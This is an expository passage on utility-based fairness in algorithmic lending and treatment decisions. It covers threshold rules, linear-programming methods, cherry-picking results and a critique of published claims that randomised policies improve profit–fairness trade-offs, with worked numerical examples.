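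Welfare can therefore be an average without being affine. Rosenfeld and Xu define welfare as an average over the population but allow each person's utility to depend on the policy itself. In one of their examples, a school uses a model to choose which students get extra help before an exit exam. In response to the policy, some of the chosen students may decline, and competition for places may favour those who are best at appearing qualified. A limit on the number of places would not by itself violate any of the four conditions, because the table already includes a value for being refused.

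### Affine in the policy or affine in the shares

The second condition, unlike the others, concerns which people end up in each situation. Under the other three alone, each person has a fixed table of their own, and the policy changes only the chances of the four entries. Welfare is then affine in the policy, meaning in the approval probabilities that the lender assigns to applicants. With the second condition, the analyst can replace the personal tables with one table per group, which makes welfare affine in the four shares. This is a stronger claim, and it implies that welfare is affine in the policy as long as the policy doesn't affect who would repay.

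Gupta and colleagues use both versions. Their opening formula for the lender's utility lets the costs and benefits depend on the applicant's features $X$, such as income or the size of the loan. In simplified notation, it is

$$U(\pi) = E\big[\pi(X)\,g(X) + (1-\pi(X))\,r(X)\big],$$

where $\pi(X)$ is the probability of approval, $g(X)$ is the expected value of approving an applicant with those features, and $r(X)$ is the expected value of refusing them. This is affine in the policy whatever $g$ and $r$ are.

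In its theoretical results, the paper drops the features from the values and writes utility as a weighted sum of the four shares. It presents this sum as the average of the opening formula over all applicants. But that step works only if the average value within each situation stays the same from one policy to another, which the opening formula does not guarantee.

To see the difference, take 100 applicants who would all repay. Half want a small loan, which is worth 4 units of utility to them, and half want a large one, which is worth 16. A refusal lowers an applicant's utility by 1 unit. If the lender approves only the small loans, the average utility is 1.5, and if it approves only the large ones, it is 7.5. The four shares are the same in both cases, because half the applicants get a loan and repay it and the other half are refused a loan they would have repaid. So no function of the shares,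 affine or otherwise, can equal the average utility in both cases. Welfare is still affine in the policy, so choosing between the two policies by coin toss gives an expected average utility of 4.5, halfway between 1.5 and 7.5.

The same problem arises for lenders. For the German credit data, Gupta and colleagues calculate the lender's gain from a repaid loan as the amount times the duration in years times the interest rate. At 10%, a one-year loan of 1,200 earns 120 and a three-year loan of 6,000 earns 1,800, yet both count equally toward the share of repaid loans. For their synthetic credit data, they use the average amount and duration across all applicants, which makes the gain a constant that would be wrong for a policy that mostly approved large loans.

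Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, study a case in which only the weaker version holds. Every user benefits from a correct prediction, but some benefit much more than others, even when their predictions and true outcomes are the same. Welfare is the average benefit, which is still an expected utility. They show that maximising accuracy, which ignores these differences, can lead to arbitrarily bad welfare, because the errors may fall on the users who would benefit most from a correct prediction.

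Gupta and colleagues' central argument requires only the weaker version. They first show that randomising between two policies gives the lender and each group the corresponding mixture of their utilities under those policies. Their proof uses the four shares, but the same result follows directly from the formula with personal values. They then show that randomised policies improve the Pareto frontier exactly when the frontier for deterministic policies has the wrong curvature for the planner's rule. This second step requires only the mixing result and a planner's rule that is convex or concave.

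Their more specific results need the stronger version. These results use two features of the tables to predict when randomising will help. One is how far the lender's gain from a repaid loan exceeds its loss from a default. The other is whether the lender and the applicants tend to benefit from the same situations, measured by multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the products. If every applicant has a different table, there is no single set of four numbers from which to calculate either feature.

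Under the weaker version, unlike the stronger one, the lender's best cut-off can differ from one applicant to the next. The bank's earlier break-even point of about 91% is for a one-year loan at 10% interest. For a three-year loan at 10% simple interest a year, it would fall to 1/1.3, or about 77%. So if loans differ in length, a single cut-off for everyone is not the most profitable rule.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, adopt the stronger version explicitly. They assume that everyone in a group has the same table, though the tables can differ between groups. If an applicant repays with probability $p$ and the lender approves them with probability $d$, the borrowers' table gives an expected utility of

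$$-5d - p + 16dp.$$

This is the earlier formula with the outcome $y$ replaced by its probability. The replacement works because the lender decides without knowing the outcome, so the chance that an applicant both gets a loan and repays it is $d$ times $p$. An applicant's other features no longer matter. Wilms and Heitz therefore treat two rules as equivalent if they approve the same fraction of each group's applicants at every level of $p$. For example, among applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, the lender could approve the half who need the money most or the half who need it least, and the two rules would count as equivalent. Wilms and Heitz acknowledge that their framework does not cover individual utility functions.

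Gupta and colleagues cite a paper by Heidari and colleagues for the assumption, but that paper does not require the stronger version. Heidari and colleagues say that the benefit could also depend on a person's features, which they leave out for simplicity.

### Amounts instead of yes or no

If there are more than two decisions or outcomes, the table gets bigger. Liang and Lu allow any finite number of each, and a group's utility is still a weighted sum with one share for every combination. If decisions or outcomes can take any value in a range, as loan amounts can, the table becomes a function of two continuous variables. Welfare can still be affine in the joint distribution of decisions and outcomes, but four shares can no longer describe that distribution.

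Linearity in the decision becomes a real restriction once the lender also chooses the loan amount. In the yes-or-no case, half a loan can only mean a 50% chance of a loan. When the amount can vary, it could mean 5,000 for certain or an even chance of 10,000 or nothing. If utility is linear in the amount, these are equally good. Someone who needs 10,000 for a van and has no use for less would prefer the gamble, while someone whose most urgent need is to pay 5,000 in overdue rent would prefer the certain amount. Both can be maximising expected utility, so the affine-utility assumption can hold for both, but neither person's utility is linear in the amount.

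Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that requiring linear benefits limits what they can express when the model predicts a number or chooses among several categories. In their experiment on predicting crime rates in American communities, the benefit is the prediction minus the true value plus 1, after rescaling so that higher values are better. Raising this benefit to the power $\alpha$ gives a utility that is curved in the prediction, so no choice of linear benefits could reproduce it.

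The curve also affects their COMPAS experiment, but only during training. Yes-or-no predictions would have made the optimisation problem non-convex, so they used a continuous score from −1 to 1 instead. For a person who will not reoffend, a score of 0 gives a benefit of 0.5, halfway between the benefits of the two possible predictions. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the utility is about 0.57, which is more than halfway. Training therefore optimises a slightly different quantity from the one that defines their measure.

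### Rescaling the table

The word "affine" also appears in a well-known theorem about utility, where it describes which utility tables are interchangeable. If a person's choices between risky prospects satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the utilities that represent those choices are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each therefore preserves the preferences they represent, as in the earlier example of shifting and rescaling the borrowers' table. The affine-utility assumption is instead about how welfare depends on the policy once the table is in place.

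The two overlap in one respect, since the axioms imply that people value prospects at their expected utility. The axioms don't imply any of the other three conditions. Rescaling can also be harmless when the affine-utility assumption fails. For example, the average utility of a group's worst-off 5% is not affine in the four shares, but doubling every entry in the table doubles that average and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Conversely, changing the COMPAS benefits from 0, 1, 1 and 1.5 to 0, 1, 1 and 1.38 is not an affine transformation, so the new table represents a different attitude to risk, but welfare is affine in the shares under both tables.

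## What does the assumption make possible?

If everyone in a group has the same utility table, the lender can work out an applicant's expected utility from a loan using only their probability of repaying. This makes it much easier to find good policies and to check existing ones.

### From a utility table to a cut-off

The borrowers' table gave an expected utility of $-5d - p + 16dp$ to an applicant who would repay with probability $p$ and whom the lender approves with probability $d$. For any table, the chances of the four situations are $dp$, $d(1-p)$, $(1-d)p$ and $(1-d)(1-p)$, so the general formula is

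$$E[V] = d(\alpha p + \beta) + \gamma p + v_{00},$$

where

$$\alpha = v_{11} - v_{10} - v_{01} + v_{00}, \qquad \beta = v_{10} - v_{00}, \qquad \gamma = v_{01} - v_{00}.$$

Only the first term depends on the decision, so the applicant gains $\alpha p + \beta$ from approval. In the borrowers' table, $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = -5$, so the gain is $16p - 5$, which is zero at the break-even probability $-\beta/\alpha = 5/16$, the 31% found earlier. Approval benefits everyone above the break-even probability when $\alpha$ is positive, and everyone below it when $\alpha$ is negative.

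The same formula applies to the lender, whose gain per unit lent is $1.1p - 1$. Wilms and Heitz assume only that a decision-maker who knew Y would approve exactly the people with Y = 1. This guarantees a positive $\alpha$ and a break-even point between 0 and 1, so a decision-maker who ignores fairness approves everyone above a single cut-off. Wilms and Heitz place no such condition on the applicants' table, because a decision can affect the people concerned in any way.

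### Why the best rules are thresholds

The harder problem is to find the most profitable policy that also meets a fairness requirement. The lender could approve any fraction of applicants at each level of $p$, but Wilms and Heitz prove that it can ignore nearly all of these policies. They show that unless the lender already uses a threshold rule, it can swap some approvals for others and earn more without changing a given group's expected utility.

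For example, suppose the lender approves three applicants who each have a 50% chance of repaying and refuses a fourth who has an 87.5% chance. By the borrowers' table, a loan is worth 3 to each of the first three and 9 to the fourth. If the lender instead refuses the three and approves the fourth, the group's total utility stays the same, but the lender's expected loss falls from 1.35 to about 0.04 (in units of one loan), so the original policy was not the best one.

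Another kind of swap involves applicants on opposite sides of their break-even point, which is about a 31% chance of repaying. A loan lowers the utility of an applicant with a 12.5% chance by 3 units and raises that of an applicant with a 50% chance by 3 units. If the lender refuses both instead of approving both, the group's total utility again stays the same, and the lender avoids an expected loss of 1.31. The best policy therefore approves people on only one side of the break-even point. If they are above it, swaps like the three-for-one exchange turn the policy into a lower-bound rule, which approves everyone above some cut-off. If they are below it, the result is an upper-bound rule, which approves everyone below a cut-off. This lender would use an upper-bound rule only if a group had to end up worse off than if the lender refused everyone.

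With several groups, every policy on the Pareto frontier uses a threshold rule for each group, usually with different cut-offs. If a policy did not use a threshold rule for one of the groups, the lender could switch to one that earned more profit and left that group's expected utility unchanged. Fairness would stay the same, because the planner judges it only by the groups' expected utilities, so the original policy could not have been on the frontier. The argument works for any pattern of justice, but only when the planner uses a single fairness score, so it does not cover equalised odds or sufficiency.

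The assumption reduces the number of rules to search. With 1,000 levels of $p$, there are $2^{1000}$ deterministic rules for each group, but only about 2,000 of them are threshold rules. Two groups therefore have about four million combinations of threshold rules. Wilms and Heitz evaluated all of them and kept the ones that no other combination beat.

### When the best rule refuses the strongest candidates

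In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a positive decision is worth 1 to people with Y = 1 and −1 to people with Y = 0, while a negative decision is worth 0 to everyone. They note that this could describe a treatment that saves the lives of patients who have a disease and causes severe side effects in those who don't. Patients benefit from treatment if their chance of having the disease is above 50%. The clinic making the decision gains 1 from treating a patient who has the disease and loses 0.5 from treating one who doesn't, so it prefers to treat everyone whose chance is above 33%. The average chance is 45% in group 0 and 62.5% in group 1, and the groups are equally large.

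The planner wants to minimize the gap in expected utility between the groups. When the gap must be below 0.18, the best policies use a lower-bound rule for group 0 and an upper-bound rule for group 1, so the clinic refuses treatment to the members of group 1 who are most likely to need it.

To see why, suppose that the clinic maximises its own gain plus $\lambda$ times the patients' gain, where $\lambda$ is a weight that can differ between groups. It treats a patient whenever

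$$(1.5p - 0.5) + \lambda(2p - 1) \ge 0.$$

The distributions that Wilms and Heitz used imply that the gap closes at a weight of about 1.3 for group 0 and −1.3 for group 1. The condition for group 0 becomes $4.1p \ge 1.8$, so the clinic treats people with $p$ above 44%. The condition for group 1 becomes $1.1p \le 0.8$, so it treats people with $p$ below 73%. The negative weight means that a benefit to group 1 counts against treatment, because it widens the gap.

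Group 0's expected utility rises from about 0.015 to 0.07, which is close to the highest it can reach. The rest of the gap has to close through losses to group 1, and the clinic can bring these about in two ways:

| Rule for group 1 | Share treated | Group 1's expected utility | Clinic's gain per member of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat above 33% (no fairness requirement) | 95% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
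| Treat below 73% | 71% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Treat above 84% | 9% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The upper-bound rule is better for the clinic because it lets the clinic refuse fewer people for the same reduction in the group's utility. Refusing one patient with a 90% chance lowers the group's total utility by 0.8 and the clinic's by 0.85. The clinic would have to refuse four patients with a 60% chance to lower the group's total by the same amount, and that would lower its own utility by 1.6.

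Both rules give group 1 the same average, but only the upper-bound rule treats people against their interests. It gives 23% of the group a treatment they should expect to harm them, and leaves the 29% with the most to gain untreated.

Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, call a policy "cherry-picking" if it accepts one person while refusing someone from the same group with a higher probability of Y = 1. In their main example, a law requires a university's admissions to have equal precision for men and women, so the same share of admitted students in each group must succeed. Precision is lower for men. Instead of lowering its cut-off for women, the university admits a few women who are almost certain to drop out, which reduces the women's precision to the men's. Favier and Calders regard group-specific cut-offs as easier to justify, since they may compensate for past bias. Cherry-picking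 rejects better-qualified members of the group the rule is supposed to help, and the poor results of those admitted can reinforce a stereotype.

People usually discuss cherry-picking as something a decision-maker does in bad faith, but Favier and Calders prove that honest optimisation can also require it. Their result connects directly to the utility table. Since a policy can't change who would repay, a group's expected utility can be written as

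$$(v_{11} - v_{01})\,p_{11} + (v_{00} - v_{10})\,p_{00} + \text{constant}.$$

If one of the two coefficients is zero or they have opposite signs, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't cherry-pick. This covers statistical parity and equality of opportunity. If both are positive, as in the borrowers' table (11 and 5), then for some groups and measures of performance, every optimal policy cherry-picks. Favier and Calders stress that this doesn't happen in every case. The condition is essentially the same as Wilms and Heitz's, that upper-bound rules can be optimal only if the applicants' break-even point lies between 0 and 1. The problem can therefore arise when a decision helps some people and harms others, which was a main reason for using a utility table.

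The planner's pattern of justice matters as much as the table. Maximin, prioritarian and sufficientarian planners never treat a benefit to any group as bad, so they never need a negative weight. If $\alpha$ is positive for both parties and averages are taken over whole groups, their best policies are always lower-bound rules. In the clinic example, a maximin planner would raise the cut-off for group 0 to at most 50%, where that group's expected utility peaks at 0.08, and make no change for group 1. The objection to upper-bound rules here is therefore largely the levelling-down objection to strict equality, although refusing the patients with the strongest claims is a further injustice.

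Group-specific cut-offs raise a separate problem, because the law may forbid using group membership in decisions. Wilms and Heitz found that a ban may not prevent such cut-offs. They examined an algorithm that predicts from US census data, without access to the group attribute, whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. When the algorithm had to reduce the gap in selection rates, it learned approximate group-specific cut-offs anyway, presumably from features that correlate with group membership. A ban can also have the perverse effect of reversing the order of candidates within a group. According to *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024), the best rule that satisfies statistical parity may do this when it cannot use group membership, but not when it can.

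### Linear programs and weighted training

When welfare is affine in the policy, mixing two policies mixes the lender's profit and the groups' utilities in the same proportions. The set of attainable combinations of profit and utilities is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Unlike thresholds on $p$, convexity doesn't require a shared table for each group. Favier and Calders trace the underlying result to a 1951 theorem that mathematicians also use to study how to divide a cake fairly.

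Convexity matters because it lets the lender use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value of a weighted sum when the constraints are also weighted sums. Suppose that group B consists of 10 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, 40 with a 52.5% chance and 50 with a 20% chance. (These numbers fit the earlier example, since 40 of the 100 would repay, and so would 30 of the best 50.) Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the fractions that the lender approves at each level. To give the group an expected utility of at least 1.22 as cheaply as possible, the lender minimises its expected loss,

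$$0.1x_1 + 16.9x_2 + 39x_3,$$

subject to

$$-0.40 + 0.94x_1 + 1.36x_2 - 0.90x_3 \ge 1.22.$$

The solution is to approve the 10 best applicants, half of the next 40 and none of the rest, at a loss of 8.55 loans. Real problems have many more levels and groups, but software can solve linear programs with millions of variables.

All four patterns of justice fit this format. A limit on the gap between two groups becomes two linear constraints, one for each direction, and a sufficientarian minimum becomes one constraint per group. For maximin, the program maximises an extra variable that may not exceed any group's expected utility. The prioritarian formula $k\min(U_A, U_B) + \max(U_A, U_B)$ equals $U_A + U_B + (k-1)\min(U_A, U_B)$, so the same method works whenever $k$ is at least 1.

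In practice, lenders don't know each applicant's chance of repaying, so they have to learn a rule from past data. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this with ordinary learning software. Its method converts fairness constraints into penalties for individual mistakes, then uses a cost-sensitive classification algorithm, which gives priority to avoiding mistakes with larger penalties. The paper used parity criteria, but the same approach works with utility tables.

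Suppose the lender gives a group's welfare a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$. Approving a repayer is worth $0.1 + 0.1(10) = 1.1$ and refusing them is worth $0.1(-1) = -0.1$, so a wrongful refusal loses 1.2. Approving a defaulter is worth $-1 + 0.1(-5) = -1.5$ and refusing them is worth 0, so a wrongful approval loses 1.5. An algorithm that minimises these losses will approve people whose chance of repaying is above $1.5/2.7$, or about 56%. With no weight on the group's welfare, the cut-off would be the lender's 91%, and as the weight grows, the cut-off falls towards the borrowers' 31%.

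The lender doesn't know the right weights in advance, so the method of Agarwal and colleagues alternates between training a classifier with the current weights and raising the weights on whichever constraints that classifier violates. They describe this as a game between a player who chooses classifiers and a player who chooses weights. The process stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing their choice. The final policy picks at random from the classifiers trained along the way. Its error and group rates are averages of theirs, which lets it come close to the lowest error that any random mixture of classifiers can achieve on the training data within the constraints.

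This method uses group membership during training but doesn't need an applicant's group to make a decision. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, documents a version in the open-source toolkit AIF360. Later theoretical work uses the same kind of weights. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) uses a separate weight for each component of a fairness measure that involves several features, such as race and gender. The usual cut-off is 50% when the goal is accuracy, and *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) describes the best fair classifier as shifting this cut-off in proportion to the weight.

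### Auditing from four counts

Under the stronger version of the assumption, an auditor can work out how a policy affects a group from the number of people in each of the four situations, without access to the model or individual files. The gap of 2.20 between groups A and B came from only these counts and the utility table, so an auditor who disagrees with the table can insert other values without collecting new data.

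The counts also show how precise the estimate is. The variance of utility within a group is

$$\sum_{d,y} p_{dy}\,v_{dy}^2 - \Big(\sum_{d,y} p_{dy}\,v_{dy}\Big)^2,$$

which is 29.59 for group A and 31.49 for group B. If the 100 applicants in each group are independent random samples, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{29.59}{100} + \frac{31.49}{100}} \approx 0.78.$$

An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 3.73. The auditor can be fairly sure that group A does better, but not by how much. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 6,100 applicants per group.

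The weighted sum makes it easy to see how much it matters that nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. In the borrowers' table, each refusal is worth either −1 or 0, and half of each group was refused. Group A's expected utility is therefore between 3.75 and 4.25, and group B's is between 1.50 and 2.00, so the gap in this sample is between 1.75 and 2.75. The true positive rate is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 47% to 100% in group A and from 38% to 100% in group B. The range for the utility gap is narrower because refusals have little effect on utility in this particular table. If a wrongful refusal were worth −10, that range would be much wider.

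Four counts are enough to measure how a policy performs, but not to tell whether a better one exists. To tell that, Wilms and Heitz also need to know how the probability of repayment is distributed within each group. They point out that estimating this distribution is still much easier than making an accurate prediction for every applicant. A regulator could use the distribution to check how far a lender's policy falls short of the best possible trade-off, without building a rival model.

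### Criteria that depend on who is approved

These advantages partly disappear when the planner compares only approved applicants, as predictive parity requires. As the coin-toss test showed, the average over approved applicants is not affine, because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the policy.

A mixture of two fair policies can therefore be unfair. Suppose a lender's first policy approves 10 people in each of two groups, and 9 of the 10 repay in each. The second approves 50 people in group A, 25 of whom repay, and 10 in group B, 5 of whom repay. Each policy satisfies predictive parity because its positive predictive value is the same in both groups, 90% under the first policy and 50% under the second. On average, an equal mixture approves 30 people in group A, 17 of whom repay, and 10 in group B, 7 of whom repay, so its positive predictive value is about 57%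 in group A and 70% in group B.

The policies that satisfy predictive parity therefore don't form a convex set, so a linear program can't search them directly. The method of Agarwal and colleagues excludes predictive parity for a related reason, since it only allows averages over groups that don't depend on the classifier's decisions. The threshold result still holds, because Wilms and Heitz prove it separately for averages over approved applicants.

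Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, found a way around the problem. A ratio is hard to handle when its target is unknown, but a fixed limit on a ratio is a linear constraint. Requiring a positive predictive value of at least 60%, for example, means

$$\frac{p_{11}}{p_{11} + p_{10}} \ge 0.6, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.4\,p_{11} - 0.6\,p_{10} \ge 0.$$

The same step works for the expected utility of approved applicants. Under the borrowers' table, requiring this utility to be at least 6 means $4p_{11} - 11p_{10} \ge 0$.

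Predictive parity requires the groups' values to be close but doesn't specify a limit, so Celis and colleagues try many limits. Suppose the lowest group's value must be at least 80% of the highest group's, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Their algorithm divides the possible values into 80 overlapping ranges, such as 60% to 76.25%. For each range, it finds the most accurate classifier that keeps every group within the range, then picks the best of the 80. On the German credit data, they compared men and women by the false discovery rate, the share of positive predictions that are wrong. The lower group's rate reached about 99% of the higher group's under their algorithm, compared with at most about 85% under the other methods they tested.

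*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) uses the same idea but simplifies the search. A policy can't change how many people would repay, so a group's true positive rate and false positive rate together determine all four of its shares. The method therefore chooses only these two rates for each group, from the convex set that mixtures of thresholds can reach. It fixes a common target for each ratio, solves a linear program and repeats this for a grid of targets. On COMPAS and a US census income dataset, it approximately satisfied statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern exact equality.

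The method must also require a minimum number of approvals in each group, because a group's positive predictive value is undefined if the lender approves nobody in it. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each additional ratio criterion multiplies the number of programs to solve. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the approach of Celis and colleagues takes around 100 programs for one ratio criterion, 10,000 for two and a million for three.

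## Does randomising decisions improve the trade-off between profit and fairness?

Agarwal and colleagues' method produces a policy that picks at random from several classifiers, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. This randomisation is a by-product of their algorithm, whereas Gupta and colleagues study randomised decisions directly. They argue that a lender who decides partly by chance can often reach combinations of profit and fairness that no fixed cut-off can.

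### What a coin toss adds

Suppose the lender has to use the same cut-off for both groups. In group B, as before, 10 of the 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 40 have a 52.5% chance and 50 have a 20% chance. In group A, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 30% chance. The bank in earlier examples lost the whole loan on a default, and it would refuse all these people. In their German Credit experiment, Gupta and colleagues instead assume that a default costs the lender only 1% of the loan. So let each loan of 100 earn 10 if the borrower repays and lose 1 otherwise. The lender then has five options:

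| Who gets a loan | Profit | Group A's utility | Group B's utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 30% chance or higher | 840 | 4.00 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| 52.5% chance or higher | 725 | 4.10 | 1.90 | 2.20 |
| 90% chance or higher | 534 | 4.10 | 0.54 | 3.56 |
| Nobody | 0 | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Without randomisation, an egalitarian planner who wants a gap below 2 must have the lender refuse everyone. With it, the lender could apply the 30% cut-off and toss a coin to decide whether to approve each applicant who clears it. Its expected profit would then be 420, and the groups would have expected utilities of 1.70 and 0.75, a gap of 0.95. The coin toss allows this compromise by making both groups worse off than they would be under the 30% cut-off alone.

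Under an equal mix of the two policies, profit and the two group utilities are halfway between their values under each policy, because all three are affine. The gap between the groups is 0.95, which is smaller than the average of the two policies' gaps, 1.15. Group A is ahead by 2.10 under one policy and behind by 0.20 under the other, so the differences partly cancel.

Lemma B.1 in the paper generalises this. The absolute gap is a convex function of the group utilities, so randomising between policies never produces a larger gap than the weighted average of the policies' gaps. The maximin rule maximises the utility of the worst-off group, which is a concave function of the group utilities, so randomising never produces a lower value than the weighted average. In the example, the worst-off group's utility is −0.60 under one policy and 1.90 under the other. The average is 0.65, and a coin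 toss between the policies gives 0.75.

Gupta and colleagues use this lemma to derive their main result, Proposition 4.1. It concerns the Pareto frontier of deterministic policies, with each policy plotted by the lender's profit and the planner's score. The frontier should be convex, like the bottom of a bowl, if the planner minimises a convex function such as the gap, and concave, like the top of a dome, if the planner maximises a concave function such as the minimum. According to the proposition, randomising improves the frontier if and only if the deterministic frontier violates this curvature.

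### Testing the proposition

The "if" half of the claim is correct. When a policy lies on the worse side of the straight line between two others, some mixture of those two beats it, by Lemma B.1.

The "only if" half is false. Suppose a public fund must make exactly 20 loans. Two groups of 100 each include 20 applicants with a 93.75% chance of repaying, whom the fund cannot tell apart, and 80 who would certainly default. The fund can lend to the 20 good applicants in group A or to the 20 in group B. By the borrowers' table, the chosen group ends up with 1.81 and the other with −0.19, so the gap is +2 under one policy and −2 under the other. Both policies have the same profit and the same absolute gap, so the deterministic frontier is a single point, which cannot have the wrong curvature. But if the fund draws 20 names at random from the 40 good applicants, both groups expect 0.81, so the gap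 disappears and profit stays the same. The worst-off group's expected utility rises from −0.19 to 0.81, so a maximin planner would also prefer the lottery.

The last step of the proof wrongly treats the stochastic frontier as equal to the hull of the deterministic one, which is that frontier with straight lines filling in its gaps and dents. Lemma B.1 shows only that a mixture scores *at least* as well as the average. In the fund's case the hull is the same single point, and the lottery lies well beyond it. The lottery would lie beyond the hull even if the fund could refuse everyone. The hull would then be a line from no profit and no gap to full profit and a gap of 2, while the lottery would give full profit and no gap.

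The proof does work when the same group is ahead under every policy in the mixture, because the absolute gap is then an ordinary difference and the mixture's gap is the average of the policies' gaps. Otherwise, the analyst has to put profit and each group's utility on separate axes, mix the policies, and then apply the planner's rule. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) similarly let the algorithm randomise and plot one group's expected error against the other's. The attainable pairs form a convex polygon, from which planners with different views on fairness can choose.

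A utilitarian planner would see no point in the fund's lottery, because total utility is the same whichever group gets the loans. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) proves that some deterministic choice always maximises total utility, because a lottery's expected total is an average of possible totals and cannot exceed the largest of them. The paper contrasts this with leximin, which maximises the smallest utility, then the second smallest, and so on. Applied to expected utilities, leximin may require a lottery. If two people want one indivisible object, any deterministic choice leaves someone with nothing, but a coin toss gives each of them half its value in expectation.

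### Asymmetric and misaligned utilities

Gupta and colleagues add two corollaries about the utility tables to predict when randomising will help. Under the first, randomising helps an egalitarian planner when the lender gains much more from a repaid loan than it loses from a default, and the advantage vanishes as the gain and loss become nearly equal. Under the second, randomising helps a maximin planner only when this asymmetry holds and the lender is misaligned with at least one group, meaning that if you multiply the matching entries in their utility tables and add the products, the total is negative.

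The fund is a counterexample to both. Its two options have equal profit however much the lender gains from a repaid loan or loses from a default. So even when the gain and the loss are exactly equal, the lottery still closes the gap and raises the minimum.

The arguments for the corollaries are informal. For the first, the paper reasons that when a lender's utilities are very asymmetric, a small change in the cut-off has a disproportionate effect on profit, so the slope of the frontier varies irregularly. It doesn't calculate that slope. For the lender in the first example, with two equally large groups, group A ahead and a shared cut-off $t$, the slope is

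$$\frac{d(\text{gap})}{d(\text{profit per applicant})} = 2\cdot\frac{16t-5}{11t-1}\cdot\frac{g_A(t)-g_B(t)}{g_A(t)+g_B(t)},$$

where $g_A(t)$ and $g_B(t)$ measure how common applicants with repayment probability $t$ are in each group. The first fraction comes from the utility tables, but the second depends only on the applicants. With the same tables, different populations can make the frontier bend either way, so the tables alone cannot settle the matter.

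Another problem with the alignment measure is that subtracting a constant from the borrowers' utilities can change its sign, even though this doesn't change how any planner ranks the policies. In the first example the measure is $10(10) + (-1)(-5) = 105$, so the lender and the borrowers count as aligned. Subtracting 12 from every entry in the borrowers' table lowers the measure to −3, so they count as misaligned.

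Lemma B.2, which links the slope to the curvature, also contains a sign error. It describes a curve with a non-positive second derivative as convex instead of concave. The proof also doesn't account for whether profit rises or falls as the cut-off goes up. Above the lender's most profitable cut-off, profit falls and the two errors cancel, so the lemma's rule is correct there, but below that cut-off the rule is reversed. Proposition 4.1 doesn't use this lemma, but both corollaries do.

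### Experiments on five datasets

The case for the corollaries therefore rests mainly on experiments. Gupta and colleagues used two artificial datasets, on credit and hiring, and three real ones. The real ones were the records of 98,859 loan applicants from a competition run by the company Home Credit, the German Credit dataset, and the records of 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis from the MIMIC-III database. For the patients, the decision is whether to put them on a ventilator and the outcome is whether they survive.

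On each dataset, they compared ordinary cut-offs with a smooth alternative, the sigmoid policy, which approves an applicant with predicted chance $h$ with probability

$$\pi(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(h-\gamma)}}.$$

The probability is 50% at $h = \gamma$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$, an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying gets a loan 27% of the time, and one with a 60% chance gets it 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at a million, the highest value in the experiments, the rule is effectively a cut-off. The experiments covered both kinds of policy, each in a shared version, with the same settings for everyone, and in a group-specific version.

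They compared whole frontiers using two measures. The first, normalised hypervolume, is the share of the space between a very bad point and an ideal point that the frontier matches or beats. Suppose profit and fairness both run from 0 to 1, and a frontier has two policies, one with profit 1 and fairness 0.2 and the other with profit 0.5 and fairness 1. Its hypervolume is 0.60. Adding a policy that scores 0.8 on both raises it to 0.78. The second measure, fairness gain, is how much fairer the best sigmoid policy is than the best cut-off at the same profit, added up over the profits that both can reach.

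For the egalitarian planner, the hypervolumes on test data were as follows:

| Dataset | Shared cut-off | Shared sigmoid | Group-specific cut-offs | Group-specific sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| MIMIC-III sepsis | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

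Under the maximin rule, randomising made almost no difference. No hypervolume on test data changed by more than 0.02, and no fairness gain exceeded 0.01. One reason may be that the coin toss in the first example narrowed the gap by leaving both groups worse off, which the maximin rule does not count as an improvement.

The most striking result, the rise from 0.63 to 0.96 on German Credit, is also one of the least reliable. On the training data, the rise was only from 0.82 to 0.91. The network that predicted repayment was right in 98% of training cases but only 72% of test cases, so it had largely memorised the data and its scores were probably far too confident. The researchers chose their policies using those training scores, so some of the advantage on new applicants may come from sigmoids being less affected by bad predictions. The fairness gain in this setting was more modest, at 0.18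 on the training data and 0.12 on the test data.

Each group also had 1,000 possible sigmoids but only 100 possible cut-offs, because every midpoint came with ten degrees of steepness. The comparison would have been fairer if the deterministic policies had also had 1,000 cut-offs.

In another respect, the experiments may understate what randomising can do. The proof of Proposition 4.1 allows any mixture of deterministic policies. Every sigmoid is such a mixture, since it is equivalent to drawing the cut-off at random from a bell-shaped distribution, but many mixtures are not sigmoids. For example, tossing a coin between cut-offs of 40% and 60% refuses everyone below 40%, approves everyone above 60% and gives everyone in between an even chance. A sigmoid cannot reproduce these level sections and sudden jumps, or the coin toss in the first example.

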